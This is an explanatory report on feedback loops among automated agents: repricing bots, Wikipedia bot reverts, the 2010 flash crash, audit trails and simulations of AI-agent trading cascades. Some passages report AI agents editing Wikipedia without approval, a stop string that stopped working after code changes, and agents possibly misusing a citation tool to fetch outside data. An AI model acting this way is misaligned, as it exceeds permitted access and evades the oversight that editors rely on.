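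Amazon's own pricing program can also take part in a chain of automated price changes. GOOD's *What do you call a thriving marketplace of robots buying nonexistent books* describes a book by an author named Bueno that attracted strange offers from resellers' programs. Amazon's price-matching program responded by lowering Amazon's price to $10.76. Bueno's royalties did not fall, because Amazon bore the cost of the cut.

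In a recent doctoral thesis, Bramante ran a custom-built pricing program against commercial ones in an online marketplace. The commercial programs were often less sophisticated than expected, but even simple ones could keep prices high under some conditions.

In *Rule-Based Pricing Algorithms and Market Outcomes* (Hillenbrand, Normann and colleagues, 2026), participants designed pricing programs that competed in pairs for 50 rounds. The programs took turns changing their prices, and the seller with the lower price made the sale. Participants could choose rules much like profnath's and bordeebook's, such as setting a price a fixed amount below or above the competitor's, but all prices had to stay between 2 and 10.

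These bounds prevented runaway prices. On average, prices stayed roughly level during a game, and the starting price strongly influenced that level. The researchers also compared 67,068 distinct sets of rules and found that every price from 2 to 10 could persist because neither seller could earn more by switching rules. Even a stable price may therefore be a poor guide to a product's cost. Real markets usually have more sellers, who can change their rules at any time.

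### Price limits on offer today

Minimum and maximum prices are now standard features of pricing tools. According to Hillenbrand and colleagues, Amazon's free tool, Automate Pricing, applies its rules only between a minimum and a maximum that the seller sets. Calzolari and Hanspach list maximum and minimum prices and profit margins among the usual settings of other tools.

One of these limits alone is not always enough. Calzolari and Hanspach reproduce a sample rule from a tool called Prisync that keeps a seller's price €5 above the cheapest competitor's, provided it is at least €5 above cost. The rule has a floor but no ceiling. If the seller's only competitor undercut it by one cent each time, both prices would rise by €4.99 a round, and nothing in the rule would stop them. The climb would be far slower than the fly book's, adding about €254 in 51 rounds.

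Some repricing tools start a new round of price changes when a price reaches its limit. Hillenbrand and colleagues describe Aura's "Oscillation Strategy", which lowers a price to its minimum and then returns it to the maximum, and Alpha Repricer's similar "Yo-Yo Repricing". If two competing sellers use such rules, their prices stay within the set limits, but the programs can keep responding to each other indefinitely.

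The RepricerExpress fault showed that a limit inside a pricing program can fail along with the program. A marketplace can make a separate check before it displays a price. The week before the fault, Amazon UK had told sellers that from 14 January 2015 they could no longer opt out of all its checks for pricing errors. EcommerceBytes reports that sellers had to set a minimum and maximum price for each product. If they didn't, Amazon would apply its own default rules and deactivate a listing when it detected a likely error. This circuit breaker works even if the seller's program has no limits or ignores them.

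Amazon also has a weaker response to rising prices. After US tariffs pushed up their costs, around a dozen sellers told Fortune that Amazon's systems had removed the "Add to Cart" or "Buy Now" buttons from their product pages when they raised prices. Removing the buttons cuts sales sharply but does not stop a pricing program from raising the price again.

Automatic checks can also block reasonable prices. In *Put pricing error software in the bin where it belongs*, a post on Amazon's forum for sellers, a bookseller complains that Amazon removed a £75 book as a pricing error, although two other copies on the site cost £180.99 and £229.99. The bookseller then sold it on eBay for £75, and adds that appeals take too long to be worth the effort.

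## Wikipedia bots that undo each other's edits

Each Wikipedia page has a public history that records nearly every edit, with its time, the account that made it, the resulting text and usually a short summary of the change. Two studies of these records reached almost opposite conclusions about the bots that edit the site. *Even good bots fight* (Tsvetkova, García-Gavilanes and colleagues, 2017) concluded that harmless bots can fight each other for years. *Operationalizing Conflict and Cooperation between Automated Software Agents in Wikipedia* (Geiger and Halfaker, 2017) replied that nearly all of the apparent fighting was routine maintenance.

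A Wikipedia bot is a program that edits pages through its own account, usually by following simple fixed rules. Bots repair links, check spelling and remove vandalism, and in 2014 they made about 15% of all edits. A revert is an edit that restores an earlier version of a page, undoing any later changes. If one bot reverts a second bot's change and the second bot makes it again, the two are in a feedback loop.

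### How a renamed page leads to reverts

When someone renames a Wikipedia article, the old title becomes a redirect, a page that sends readers to the new title. Geiger and Halfaker trace what happened to "Japan-United States relations", spelled with a hyphen. In July 2008, an editor renamed the article to replace the hyphen with a longer dash. In February 2009, another editor renamed it again to put spaces around the dash. The original title now led to a redirect, which led to the article. Several bots look for such double redirects, and within five hours one called Xqbot had pointed the original title directly to the article.

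Seven months later, a third editor removed the spaces. DarknessBot then pointed the original title back to where it had led before Xqbot's edit. This counts as a revert because it restored the page's earlier text exactly. Another 24 similar edits to the article's other redirects, made within a few minutes, also count as reverts.

These two bots ran the same code and followed the same rule, although Tsvetkova and colleagues mentioned them to journalists as an example of conflict. Both were responding to people who renamed the article, and neither would have edited the redirect again without another rename.

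One person's edit could also set off a cascade across many languages through the links between editions, without any bot malfunctioning. Until 2013, each article contained its own list of links to the same article in other languages. If an editor renamed an English article, bots updated the link in every other edition where they were active. If someone then restored the old title, the bots changed the links back, and these corrections counted as reverts in all those editions.

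A real loop can start when a rename leaves two bots with conflicting instructions. On 20 August 2009, Wikipedia's editors decided to move articles from the category "Super NES games" to one with the console's full name. An administrator gave the task to Cydebot but forgot to remove an old redirect from the long category name to the short one. RussBot, which moves articles out of redirected categories, put them all back, and Cydebot moved them again. RussBot's developer soon noticed, removed the redirect and suggested a change to Cydebot that would prevent a repeat.

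### What the count of reverts showed

Tsvetkova and colleagues examined 13 language editions of Wikipedia from 2001 to 2010. They computed a hash, a short code derived from the full text, for each version of an article. If two versions had the same hash, the later edit had restored the earlier version, and the researchers counted it as a revert of whoever had made the first change after the restored version. To find the bots, they collected 6,627 accounts with names like "bot" or a place on Wikipedia's list of active bots, then checked the accounts' user pages, which left 1,549 bots.

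Over the ten years, bots on English Wikipedia reverted other bots an average of 105 times each, while people reverted other people an average of 3 times each. The bot average was 24 on German Wikipedia and 185 on Portuguese Wikipedia. These figures are per account, and bots make far more edits than people do. Tsvetkova and colleagues point out that, per edit, bots revert less often than people and the difference between the German and Portuguese bots disappears. They do not claim that bots fight more than people.

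The researchers based their case that bots fight on how pairs of bots behaved over time. They gave each pair a score that rose by one when the first bot reverted the second and fell by one when the second reverted the first. A score that stays near zero after many reverts means each bot has undone the other's work about equally often. Pairs of bots had more balanced scores than pairs of people. The typical gap between reverts was about a month for bots, whereas people's gaps clustered around two minutes, a day and a year. Some exchanges between bots went on for years.

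Tsvetkova and colleagues concluded that bots designed to collaborate "may end up in continuous disagreement", probably because their owners had no formal way to coordinate. They added that reverts between bots were a small share of bots' edits and came mostly from bots that maintained language links. They expected the conflict to have ended in 2013, when many Wikipedia editions moved those links to Wikidata, a shared database.

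### What the edits were for

Geiger and Halfaker, who worked for the Wikimedia Foundation, the nonprofit that runs Wikipedia, collected 561,936 reverts between bots on articles in seven language editions, up to the end of 2016. Half of the reverts came more than 62 days after the edit they undid. Two bots in a loop would keep reverting each other on the same article, but in 93.9% of cases the bot whose edit had been undone never reverted the other bot on that article.

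The researchers worked out what the bots were doing from their edit summaries, in which English Wikipedia requires bots to describe their work. They identified more than 60 recurring phrases, linked each to a type of task and checked random samples of the edits themselves. Redirects and language links accounted for 95.8% of the reverts.

The researchers estimated that no more than 4% of reverts between bots were real conflicts, a cautious limit because it counts every revert they could not classify. For a closer estimate, they kept only reverts that came within 180 days and involved two bots that had reverted each other more than once on the same page. After they removed routine types of work, 3,007 reverts remained, or about 0.5% of the total. These include 962 unclassified reverts.

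The share may have been higher in the years that Tsvetkova and colleagues studied. Reverts between bots on English articles rose more than sevenfold from 2010 to 2013, when bots were removing language links that Wikidata had made redundant. Those removals increased the total without adding conflicts. Both studies also miss cases in which a bot undid only part of an edit, because they count only reverts that returned a page exactly to an earlier version. No study seems to have repeated the count for the years since 2016.

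### Two loops that were real

Mathbot maintained alphabetical lists of mathematical topics and wrote each link in a long form that gave the article's name twice. Every month or two, FrescoBot shortened these links, and Mathbot's next daily update restored the long form. The loop lasted from April 2010 to October 2012 and included 41 reverts. Neither developer intended the conflict, whereas AI agents with conflicting tasks may obstruct each other deliberately. The two forms of the link look the same to readers, which probably helped the loop go unnoticed for so long. Mathbot's developer fixed the problem after someone raised it on a discussion page.

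A much faster loop began in July 2016. CyberBot II was supposed to add archived copies of web pages to references with dead links, but a bug made it delete part of the reference instead. AnomieBOT repaired the reference, and CyberBot II damaged it again. On an article about the foreign relations of the Central African Republic, the bots made 41 reverts in four days, or about one every 2 hours and 20 minutes. They reverted each other 396 times across 15 pages before CyberBot II's developer switched it off and fixed the bug.

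CyberBot II's edit summaries still read "Rescuing 1 sources" while the bot was deleting sources. The log accurately recorded the text and time of each edit, but the faulty program wrote the summaries. Someone who relied on the summaries alone would have classified the damage as maintenance. Geiger and Halfaker caught it because they also examined the edits and the discussions about them.

A speed limit would not have stopped either loop. English Wikipedia usually limits bots to 20 edits per minute, and even the faster pair averaged only about four reverts an hour across all 15 pages. A limit on how often a bot may repeat the same change to the same page would have worked, like the weekly limit on out-of-office replies. But it would interfere with useful bots. On the page where editors report vandals to administrators, for example, some bots add reports and others remove those that an administrator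 has handled. This routine accounted for 54,946 reverts.

### Why the log supported both readings

The two studies largely agree on which edits took place but differ on whether a revert counts as a conflict, which depends on what each bot was supposed to do.

Tsvetkova and colleagues also combined each pair of bots' reverts across all articles. If Xqbot updates a redirect that DarknessBot last edited, and DarknessBot later updates a different one that Xqbot last edited, the combined score shows a balanced exchange, although neither page has gone back and forth. Geiger and Halfaker counted each page separately, so most of these exchanges disappeared from their count.

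In Geiger and Halfaker's data, about 30,600 reverts between bots came within 180 days of the edit they undid and were part of a repeated exchange on one page. Roughly nine in ten of these were routine work, such as following a series of renames. An automatic alarm that treated all such reverts as conflicts would therefore have been wrong about 90% of the time.

The number of reverts can also be misleading. In March 2013, a bot called Addbot undid 146,614 edits by other bots on English Wikipedia in 20 days. According to its approval request, it was deleting language links already stored in Wikidata. Its operator, Adam Shoreland, had also asked other language editions for permission and set up a public page to coordinate the work. Without these records, the edit log could make Addbot look out of control.

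Until November 2011, Wikipedia kept no record of accounts losing their official bot status, which often happened when a bot became inactive. Researchers therefore had to reconstruct the list of past bots from names, user pages and categories.

### Approval and named operators

As of May 2024, the English Wikipedia's bot policy requires approval for each task a bot performs. The operator describes the task in a public request and shows that other editors support it. The Bot Approvals Group, a committee of experienced volunteers, usually orders a short supervised trial before it decides. The bot needs its own account, whose page must identify the operator. The operator must answer questions and repair any damage. Many bots have a stop button that other editors can use, and administrators can block a bot that malfunctions.

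These rules let an investigator compare a bot's edits with its approved task and ask a named person about any difference, which the edit log alone would not allow. Wikipedia's editors had already noticed and resolved every conflict that Geiger and Halfaker found, although conflicts that nobody had discussed would have been harder for the researchers to recognise.

Approval covers one bot's task at a time, so it does not prevent every loop that arises from how two tasks combine. It also does not settle disagreements about what bots should do. Mathbot also linked to redirects, which other bots "fixed" in line with Wikipedia's guidelines. Its developer considered the links useful and wanted the other bots to make an exception. The dispute took two months and 17,500 words to resolve, and ended with Mathbot keeping separate lists for the mathematicians who wanted them.

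### AI agents that edit without approval

In early March 2026, an AI agent called TomWikiAssist began editing English Wikipedia and created several articles. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that volunteers recognised the writing as AI-generated and that the agent then disclosed it was an AI. An editor blocked it. According to Gizmodo, the agent wrote on its blog that it had been told to edit Wikipedia but had chosen the articles itself.

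Some editors argued that the existing policy covered such agents, because it treats fast or large-scale careless editing the same way whether a person or a program does it. Others replied that an AI agent can edit at a human pace and volume. Finding a responsible operator was also difficult. TomWikiAssist volunteered a person's full name, but an agent could invent one, and Wikipedia strictly limits disclosing users' identities.

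Editors also had no reliable way to stop TomWikiAssist. One posted a string of characters designed to stop agents based on Anthropic's Claude models, and TomWikiAssist stopped posting. The same string failed about a week later, probably because the operator had changed the agent's code in the meantime. An editor found signs of the change in the code's public history.

Later that month, the English edition tightened its rules on AI-generated text. The previous guideline prohibited only new articles written from scratch by AI, while the new one also covers text added to existing articles (Adair, 2026, *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*). Editors may still use a language model to suggest improvements to their own writing, and translation is also still allowed (Semafor, 2026, *Wikipedia bans use of AI to ‘generate or rewrite’ articles*).

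In October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation published a list of edits by AI agents that it believes OpenAI operated. The foundation said that the edits were not on pages visible to general readers and that almost all were tests (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Wikimedia Says OpenAI Agents Edited Its Wikis*, 2026). Some were potentially malicious attempts to use a citation tool to fetch data from other sites, according to Greig's *Wikimedia Foundation* (2026). The foundation had a record of the edits, but because nobody had followed the rules on disclosure and approval, it had no approved task to compare them with and no named operator to ask.

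## The flash crash of 6 May 2010

On 6 May 2010, US share prices fell by 5 to 6% in a few minutes and recovered almost as quickly. This event, known as the flash crash, is now a standard precedent in forecasts about AI traders. The markets had no single record like Wikipedia's edit history, and investigators needed almost five months to reconstruct what happened. Experts still dispute the cause.

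The main account is a report dated 30 September 2010 by the staffs of two US regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which oversees share trading, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). The blog post *Flash Crash report released* (2010) reproduces the report's summary.

### The contract and the traders

A futures contract is an agreement to buy or sell something at a fixed price on a later date. The E-Mini is a futures contract on the S&P 500 share index and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). In May 2010, each contract represented about $55,000 worth of shares. An investor who owns shares can hedge against a fall in their price by selling E-Minis, which earns money if the index drops.

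Market makers are firms that offer to buy and sell at the same time, at slightly different prices, and earn the difference. Their offers add to a market's liquidity, the ease with which people can trade large amounts without moving the price much. High-frequency traders use programs that buy and sell within fractions of a second. As a group, those trading the E-Mini rarely held more than three or four thousand contracts at once.

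Arbitrage means buying something where it is cheap and selling it, or an equivalent, where it costs more. If the E-Mini falls below the value of the shares it represents, arbitrageurs buy E-Minis and sell either the shares or SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500 and trades like a share. This brings the prices back together, so a fall in one market soon reaches the other.

### From 2:32 to 2:51

News about the European debt crisis had already unsettled the markets that day. By 2:30 p.m. New York time, the Dow Jones share index was down about 2.5%. The value of buy orders waiting in the E-Mini market had dropped from nearly $6 billion in the early morning to $2.65 billion.

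At 2:32, a mutual fund company began selling 75,000 E-Minis, worth about $4.1 billion, to hedge shares it owned. Officials identified the company to the press as Waddell & Reed. The company used a program from Barclays Capital but chose the settings itself. The program was set to sell 9% of the number of contracts traded in the previous minute, without regard to price or time. In an earlier sale at least as large, the company had combined manual trading with several programs that also considered price and time, and selling the first 75,000 contracts had taken more than five hours. This time, the whole order took about 20 minutes.

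High-frequency traders probably bought the first contracts and built up a combined holding of about 3,300. Between 2:41 and 2:44, they sold about 2,000 of these, competing for buyers with Waddell & Reed's program. They also kept buying and selling, and accounted for nearly 140,000 contracts, or a third of all trading. The E-Mini fell by about 3% in those four minutes. Arbitrageurs bought the cheaper E-Minis and sold SPY or individual shares, and SPY also fell by about 3%.

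With few other buyers left, the high-frequency traders began passing contracts rapidly among themselves, which the staff report compares to a game of "hot potato". Between 2:45:13 and 2:45:27, they traded over 27,000 contracts, about half of all trading, but added only about 200 to their combined holdings. The price fell another 1.7% in those seconds. The remaining buy orders were worth about $58 million, less than 1% of the morning's level.

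At 2:45:28, the CME's system stopped E-Mini trading for five seconds. When trading resumed, the price steadied and soon began to rise, and SPY followed. Waddell & Reed's program kept selling until about 2:51, while both prices were climbing. The main indexes ended the day about 3% below the previous day's close.

### How a five-second pause stopped the fall

The pause came from a circuit breaker that did not require a large fall. Many traders leave stop-loss orders, instructions to sell if the price drops to a chosen level. One such sale can push the price low enough to trigger the next, and so on. CFTC and SEC's *Preliminary Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010) explains that the CME's system checks whether the latest price would set off a series of these orders. If their combined effect would move the E-Mini by more than six points, trading pauses. At the day's low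 of 1,056, six points was less than 0.6% of the price.

The CME can make this check because it sees the orders waiting in its own market, but in the fly book case each bookseller knew only its own pricing rule.

The price began to recover right after the five-second pause, which suggests that the pause helped, although so large a fall might have attracted buyers anyway. Most people can't decide to trade that quickly, so programs probably placed many of the new buy orders. The CME's system had also paused E-Mini trading several times during the financial crisis in the fall of 2008.

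### The loop between selling and volume

Waddell & Reed's program set its selling speed according to trading volume. High volume usually means that a market can absorb a large sale, but on 6 May much of the volume came from high-frequency traders reselling contracts. Each resale counted towards the volume, so the program sold faster, and its sales gave the high-frequency traders more contracts to resell. *Positive Feedback and the Flash Crash* (2010) identifies this loop as the source of the crash.

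The loop's gain depends on how often each contract changes hands. Suppose each contract the program sells adds m contracts to that minute's volume, counting the first sale and all the resales it causes. The program then sells 0.09 × m more contracts in the next minute. If nobody resells the contract, m is 1 and the gain is only 0.09. With five resales, m is 6 and the gain is 0.54, so the effect still dies out. The gain exceeds 1 only if m is greater than about 11, which requires more than ten resales within the minute.

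The trading records are not enough to calculate m, because they include how many contracts changed hands but not which trades would have happened anyway, so it is unclear whether the loop could have grown without other sellers. It could not have continued forever, because the program was limited to 75,000 contracts.

The timing also suggests that the heavy trading between 2:41 and 2:44 mattered more to the loop than the 15 seconds of hot-potato trading. The program based its selling on trading volume over the previous minute, so most of the extra selling caused by the 15-second burst would have come after the pause. The earlier trading had more time to speed up the program while the price was falling.

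The program sold about 35,000 contracts by 2:45 and the other 40,000 or so during the recovery. It sold an average of 2,700 a minute before the recovery and about 7,000 a minute during it, although it probably sold faster than 2,700 a minute during the steepest part of the fall. Its rapid selling was not enough to keep prices down once buyers had returned.

### How some shares fell to a penny

A second crisis began in individual shares at about 2:45, just before the E-Mini recovered. Many firms that normally offered to buy and sell shares had circuit breakers in their own trading systems, and the fall in prices across the market caused many of these systems to pause at about the same time.

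Employees then had to decide whether to resume trading. Some wondered whether the prices came from faulty data, and a number feared a catastrophe they had not yet heard about. Some firms came back with less attractive offers, and many withdrew completely. Each firm had good reason to pause, but together the pauses removed buyers while sell orders kept arriving. The CME's pause did not have this effect because it stopped buyers and sellers at the same time.

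More sell orders than usual also reached the exchanges. Some firms that normally fill small investors' orders themselves sent most of them to the exchanges that afternoon, and falling prices triggered many stop-loss orders.

Some of these orders had no real buyers. Market makers had to offer both a buying and a selling price at all times, so those that did not want to trade could post "stub quotes", such as an offer to buy at one cent or to sell at $100,000. When no better offer remained, an order to sell at the best available price traded at the stub quote, and shares in the consulting firm Accenture sold for a penny.

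Trading limits at a single exchange may have made the crash worse, though the preliminary report did not settle the question. The New York Stock Exchange slowed trading in a share when its price moved too quickly, but other exchanges kept trading it. According to the report, critics argued that this sent sell orders to exchanges with fewer buyers, while others thought the slower trading had attracted buyers who absorbed some of the selling.

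Extreme prices were rare. Between 2:40 and 3:00, about two billion shares changed hands, over 98% of them within 10% of their 2:40 price. But more than 20,000 trades, in over 300 shares and funds, were made at prices at least 60% away from the 2:40 level. That evening, the exchanges and the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which supervises US brokers, agreed to cancel these trades.

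The sale of an investor who had sold at 55% below the 2:40 price was not cancelled. The prospect of cancellation may also have discouraged buyers during the crash. If a firm bought a share cheaply and sold futures to hedge it, cancelling the purchase would leave the firm with only the futures. Several firms told investigators they had considered this risk when deciding whether to keep trading.

### The dispute over the cause

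The CME objected to the attention given to Waddell & Reed's order. It pointed out that the 75,000 contracts were only 1.3% of the day's E-Mini volume and less than 9% of the volume while the program ran. It also described the order as a legitimate hedge in a market that was already falling.

These percentages are accurate but understate the order's effect, because they compare it with total volume, which includes every resale. A better comparison is with fundamental traders, who buy or sell to change their holdings and do not expect to reverse the trade within minutes. Between 2:32 and 2:45, fundamental sellers sold over 80,000 contracts net, while fundamental buyers bought only about 50,000 net. The program's 35,000 contracts exceeded this gap of about 30,000, so without them, all else equal, fundamental buyers could have absorbed all the fundamental selling.

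This supports the staff's view that the order mattered, but does not show that it was the only cause. More than half of the fundamental selling came from others, and the company's earlier large sale had not caused a crash. In his statement *Crash Cart*, CFTC commissioner Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit". Traders also had doubts, and Euromoney's *Securities trading* suggested that the hot-potato explanation might be misleading.

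In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko and colleagues studied high-frequency traders using the CME's records of E-Mini trading on 6 May and the three previous days. They classified only 16 of the 15,422 traders active on 6 May as high-frequency traders. These traders did not start the crash, and they traded much as they had on the other days. They bought or sold just as prices were about to change and kept their holdings small. When there were few other buyers, this behaviour made the fall worse, because they soon resold what they had bought. The study helps explain how ordinary trading programs can amplify a fall, but not why the fall began that afternoon, since the same programs had caused no crash earlier in the week.

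Menkveld and Yueshen emphasised the links between markets. Arbitrageurs normally absorb selling in futures by buying the futures and selling shares to people who want them. Menkveld and Yueshen found that arbitrage between the E-Mini and SPY broke down shortly before the E-Mini reached its low, so E-Mini sellers had to rely on the few buyers in their own market. This could explain why the last part of the fall was so steep, but not the earlier 3% drop, which happened while arbitrage was still transferring selling pressure to shares. It is also unclear why the arbitrageurs stopped, though the staff thought that prices were moving too fast for them to be able or willing to continue.

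In April 2015, almost five years after the crash, US authorities charged Navinder Sarao, who traded E-Minis from his parents' house in west London, with manipulating the market. Sarao had used a program for spoofing, which means misleading other traders by placing orders with the intention of cancelling them. The program placed large sell orders slightly above the market price and moved them as the price changed, so they gave the impression of heavy selling but rarely led to a trade. Sarao pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud in 2016, and in 2020 a judge sentenced him to time served and a year of home detention.

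The CFTC alleged that Sarao's orders contributed to the imbalance between sellers and buyers on 6 May. This is plausible because they made up a substantial part of all the sell orders waiting in the E-Mini market. But Sarao used similar methods on many other days without causing a crash, and by the CFTC's own account he switched the program off at about 2:40, just before the steepest fall. His conviction for manipulating the market therefore does not show that he caused the crash.

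These explanations are largely compatible. Sarao's orders may have weakened a nervous market before Waddell & Reed's program added unusually fast selling. High-frequency trading then raised the volume and sped the program up, and the failure of arbitrage left the E-Mini with few buyers. Nobody knows how much each factor contributed, because the crash can't be repeated with one of them removed.

### Why the reconstruction took almost five months

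The futures market was the easiest to reconstruct because all E-Mini trading takes place on the CME, which therefore held the complete record. The preliminary report, published twelve days after the crash, described a trader who had sold from about 2:32 to 2:51 and accounted for about 9% of the volume. It did not yet present this trader as the trigger. Investigators were still examining several possibilities, including links between futures and shares, stop-loss orders and the exchanges' differing rules.

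Trading in shares was harder to reconstruct because the same shares traded on many exchanges and private venues. Investigators had to combine millions of trades and hundreds of millions of data points, which firms had not recorded in a standard format. The SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) describes the systems regulators used before they had a combined record. One covered orders for Nasdaq-listed shares, and another covered options, which are contracts that give the right to buy or sell a share at a set price. Regulators asked brokers which customer was behind a trade. They could follow an order from one system to another only if both systems recorded some of the same details, and often they did not.

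Even a complete record of trades could not have explained why so many buyers disappeared, because it would show that a firm had stopped trading but not the reason. SEC and CFTC staff learned about firms' automatic pauses and fears of faulty data by interviewing the firms. *Statement by SEC Chairman Schapiro and CFTC Chairman Gensler* (2010) mentions these interviews alongside the data analysis.

Outsiders could check little of this work. US law generally forbids the CFTC from revealing information about individual traders, and the final report does not name the company behind the sale.

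### Price limits for individual shares

The existing market-wide circuit breakers did not activate on 6 May. In June 2010, the SEC approved a trial of circuit breakers for individual shares in the S&P 500. If a share's price moved by 10% within five minutes, all US markets had to stop trading it for five minutes, so sellers could not avoid the pause by using another exchange. In September, the SEC extended the trial to the shares of about 1,000 large companies and to some exchange-traded funds. Exchange-traded funds, which include SPY, made up about 70% of the securities that had fallen by 60% or more on 6 May.

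A pause of this kind starts only after a trade at an extreme price. The staff report therefore suggested a price band, which blocks trades outside a set range while others continue. US markets began introducing such bands in 2013 under a rule called Limit Up-Limit Down. For most large companies' shares, the band extends 5% above and below the average price over the previous five minutes. If that average is $40, nobody can sell the share for less than $38. If the price stays at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in the share pauses for five minutes. The SEC also banned stub quotes in late 2010.

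A price band does not stop a slower fall, because the average price it is based on falls too. It can also interfere with arbitrage. On 24 August 2015, when share prices dropped sharply at the opening, the bands led to almost 1,300 pauses in 471 shares and funds. A trader cannot easily judge what a fund is worth when several of the shares it holds have stopped trading, so pauses in some shares can keep buyers away from others.

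Regulators also lowered the first threshold for market-wide circuit breakers from a 10% fall to a 7% fall. The breakers halted trading on four days in March 2020.

### What the Consolidated Audit Trail records

On 26 May 2010, 20 days after the crash, the SEC proposed a single record of orders across all US share and options markets. It expected the record to help regulators detect fraud, reconstruct market events and understand the causes of unusual activity (SEC, 2010). The SEC adopted the rule requiring this system, called the Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT), in 2012 and approved a detailed plan in 2016. The system was not fully in place until July 2024, according to the exchanges.

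Exchanges and brokers report when someone places an order, sends it on, receives it, changes it, cancels it or completes a trade. The CAT links these reports, so a regulator can follow an order from a customer's broker through a second broker to an exchange, even if each firm gave it a different number. Records of cancelled orders also help regulators detect spoofing.

The Consolidated Audit Trail (CAT) would have made share trading during the flash crash much easier to reconstruct. It does not cover futures, so it would contain neither Waddell & Reed's E-Mini orders nor Sarao's, and investigators would still have to combine it with the CME's records. The CAT links the steps of a single order, but it does not link one trader's order to another trader's response. If a program sells because the price has dropped, the CAT records the earlier trades and the sale, but not that those trades led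 to the sale.

When trading is fast, records from two firms also may not show which acted first, because the firms' clocks can differ slightly. The SEC's latest proposal would require most firms to keep their clocks within 50 milliseconds of official time, according to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026). During the hot-potato trading, high-frequency traders traded about 1,800 contracts a second, or about 90 every 50 milliseconds.

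### Cost, privacy and the plan for the SEC to take over

When the SEC approved the plan in 2016, it expected the CAT to cost about $55.8 million a year. The initial 2025 budget was over $248 million, partly because trading had grown. The plan assumed about 14.6 trillion records a year, but the CAT received 154 trillion in 2024. After the SEC relaxed some requirements, the budget for 2026 fell to about $156 million.

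In July 2025, a federal appeals court struck down the SEC's arrangement for funding the Consolidated Audit Trail but left the system intact (Sidley, *Eleventh Circuit Vacates SEC’s 2023 Funding Order for the Consolidated Audit Trail*, 2025). The court found it unreasonable that the exchanges could pass all their costs on to brokers while keeping control of the system (National Law Review, *A CAT-astrophic Funding Model?*, 2025). In March 2026, the SEC approved a two-year replacement that divides the cost of each trade equally between the exchange, the buyer's broker and the seller's broker. Opponents challenged it in court the same month.

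Critics also object to how much information the government collects about investors. The Cato Institute, a libertarian research organisation, describes the CAT as a surveillance system that lets the SEC track every investor and trade. The American Securities Association, an industry group, called it "a honeypot of sensitive investor information" that could attract hackers. A separate lawsuit disputes the SEC's authority to require the system. An opinion piece in the Washington Examiner argued that changing the rules cannot fix a constitutional violation, and that only a court can decide whether there is one.

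The SEC has removed most of the personal information in stages. In 2020, it dropped the requirement to collect social security numbers, dates of birth and account numbers. In February 2025, it did the same for the names, addresses and birth years of US individuals. In January 2026, it made these changes permanent and allowed the system's operators to delete details they had already collected. The changes reduce the harm a data theft could cause, but they mean that regulators must still use the older request system to ask brokers who placed an order.

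On 20 November 2026, the SEC proposed to run the CAT itself, with money from Congress. Exchanges and brokers would still report substantially the same information, but to the SEC or an organisation it chooses (Randall, 2026, *SEC proposes overhaul of Consolidated Audit Trail to cut costs*). Several of the largest exchanges and the brokers' association SIFMA had supported public funding, and FINRA (2026) had argued that the CAT is essential for overseeing the markets. The SEC is accepting comments until 25 January 2027 and has not said when it will decide.

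## Trading by AI agents and the risk of market cascades

In the flash crash, Waddell & Reed's program followed a fixed rule. An AI agent can decide for itself what to trade and when, which might make such crashes more likely or larger. Nobody appears to have publicly traced a market cascade to AI agents built on language models, so the concern is based on simulations and officials' warnings.

### How much AI agents trade today

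AI agents seem to do little trading so far. In *Agents of change*, a speech given in June, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability said that trading firms mostly use autonomous AI for lower-risk tasks such as research, but that this could change quickly (Breeden, 2026). In November, *Agentic traders ‘a long way off’, say their human counterparts* reported on Risk.net that traders expected to keep their jobs for a while because of the risk of rogue agents and the value of human relationships (St. Clair, 2026). The traders know the work well, but they also have a personal stake in whether agents replace them.

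Small investors already use AI for advice. *Decorrelating the Advice Layer* (Kohli, 2026) cites a March 2026 survey of 938 US investors in which 62% used AI tools for investment decisions. The figure does not measure how many let an agent place the trades. But people who follow the same chatbot's advice could sell at the same time even if they place every order themselves.

No one has traced a market cascade to AI agents, but this is only weak evidence that agents have played no part in one. Goldstein (2026), in *AI Trading in Financial Markets*, points out that researchers have no data on which traders use which algorithms.

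### A simulated market with AI advisers

Kohli, an independent researcher, simulated a market in which AI agents manage part of investors' money. Each client's agent forms a view of the market, chooses investments, checks the risk and trades. The agents follow rules and are not language models, but Kohli used measurements of real models to set how closely their views agree. The simulation draws on the daily returns of 20 large US companies from 1990 to 2022, and the agents' trades push prices up or down. In the standard version, agents manage 5% of the market.

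Two automatic rules cause much of the selling. Half of the agents sell shares when prices become more volatile than their client's target allows. Three in ten halve a client's investments after a loss of more than 15% and buy back once the loss has shrunk to half that. Clients also consult their agents more often after large price moves, which leads to more trades then.

Selling by formula caused concern in October 1987, when institutions managed $60–90 billion of shares under "portfolio insurance" formulas, which required selling as prices fell. Kohli worries that AI advisers could bring similar rules to millions of small investors.

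### The monoculture floor

When clients' AI agents make similar decisions, the clients do not act as independent investors, and some shared risk remains however many of them there are. Kohli calls this remaining risk the "monoculture floor".

The average correlation between two agents' views depends partly on how likely two random clients are to use the same provider. That chance is about 66%, because one provider had 80.5% of worldwide chatbot use in September 2026. Kohli assumes that 40% of the variation in agents' views comes from their clients' circumstances and 60% from the AI models. Agents from the same provider share all of the variation that comes from the models, while agents from different providers share 48% of it because different models tend to agree. The average correlation is therefore 0.6 × (0.66 + 0.34 × 0.48), or about 0.49.

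With many clients, the effective number of independent investors is 1 divided by this correlation, or about 2.0. Spreading the clients evenly over very many providers would raise it only to 3.5, because different providers' models would still be partly correlated.

The result depends heavily on the 40% figure, for which Kohli gives no measurement. If clients' circumstances accounted for 80% of the variation, the agents would behave like about six independent investors.

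### The synchronized-liquidation multiplier

The "synchronized-liquidation multiplier" is the factor by which the agents' selling enlarges an initial fall in prices. The fall causes some agents to sell, which lowers prices further, and other agents then respond. If the gain, g, is the size of each further fall relative to the one before it, the total fall is the initial fall divided by 1 − g, the same formula as for the size of a branching chain. An initial fall of 2% becomes 4% at a gain of 0.5 and 10% at a gain of 0.8.

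The gain is the product of four quantities:

- the agents' share of the market
- the fraction of their money that follows a rule to sell after losses
- how much the rule sells for a given fall
- how far each sale moves the price

There is therefore a critical market share at which the gain reaches 1 and the formula no longer gives a finite fall.

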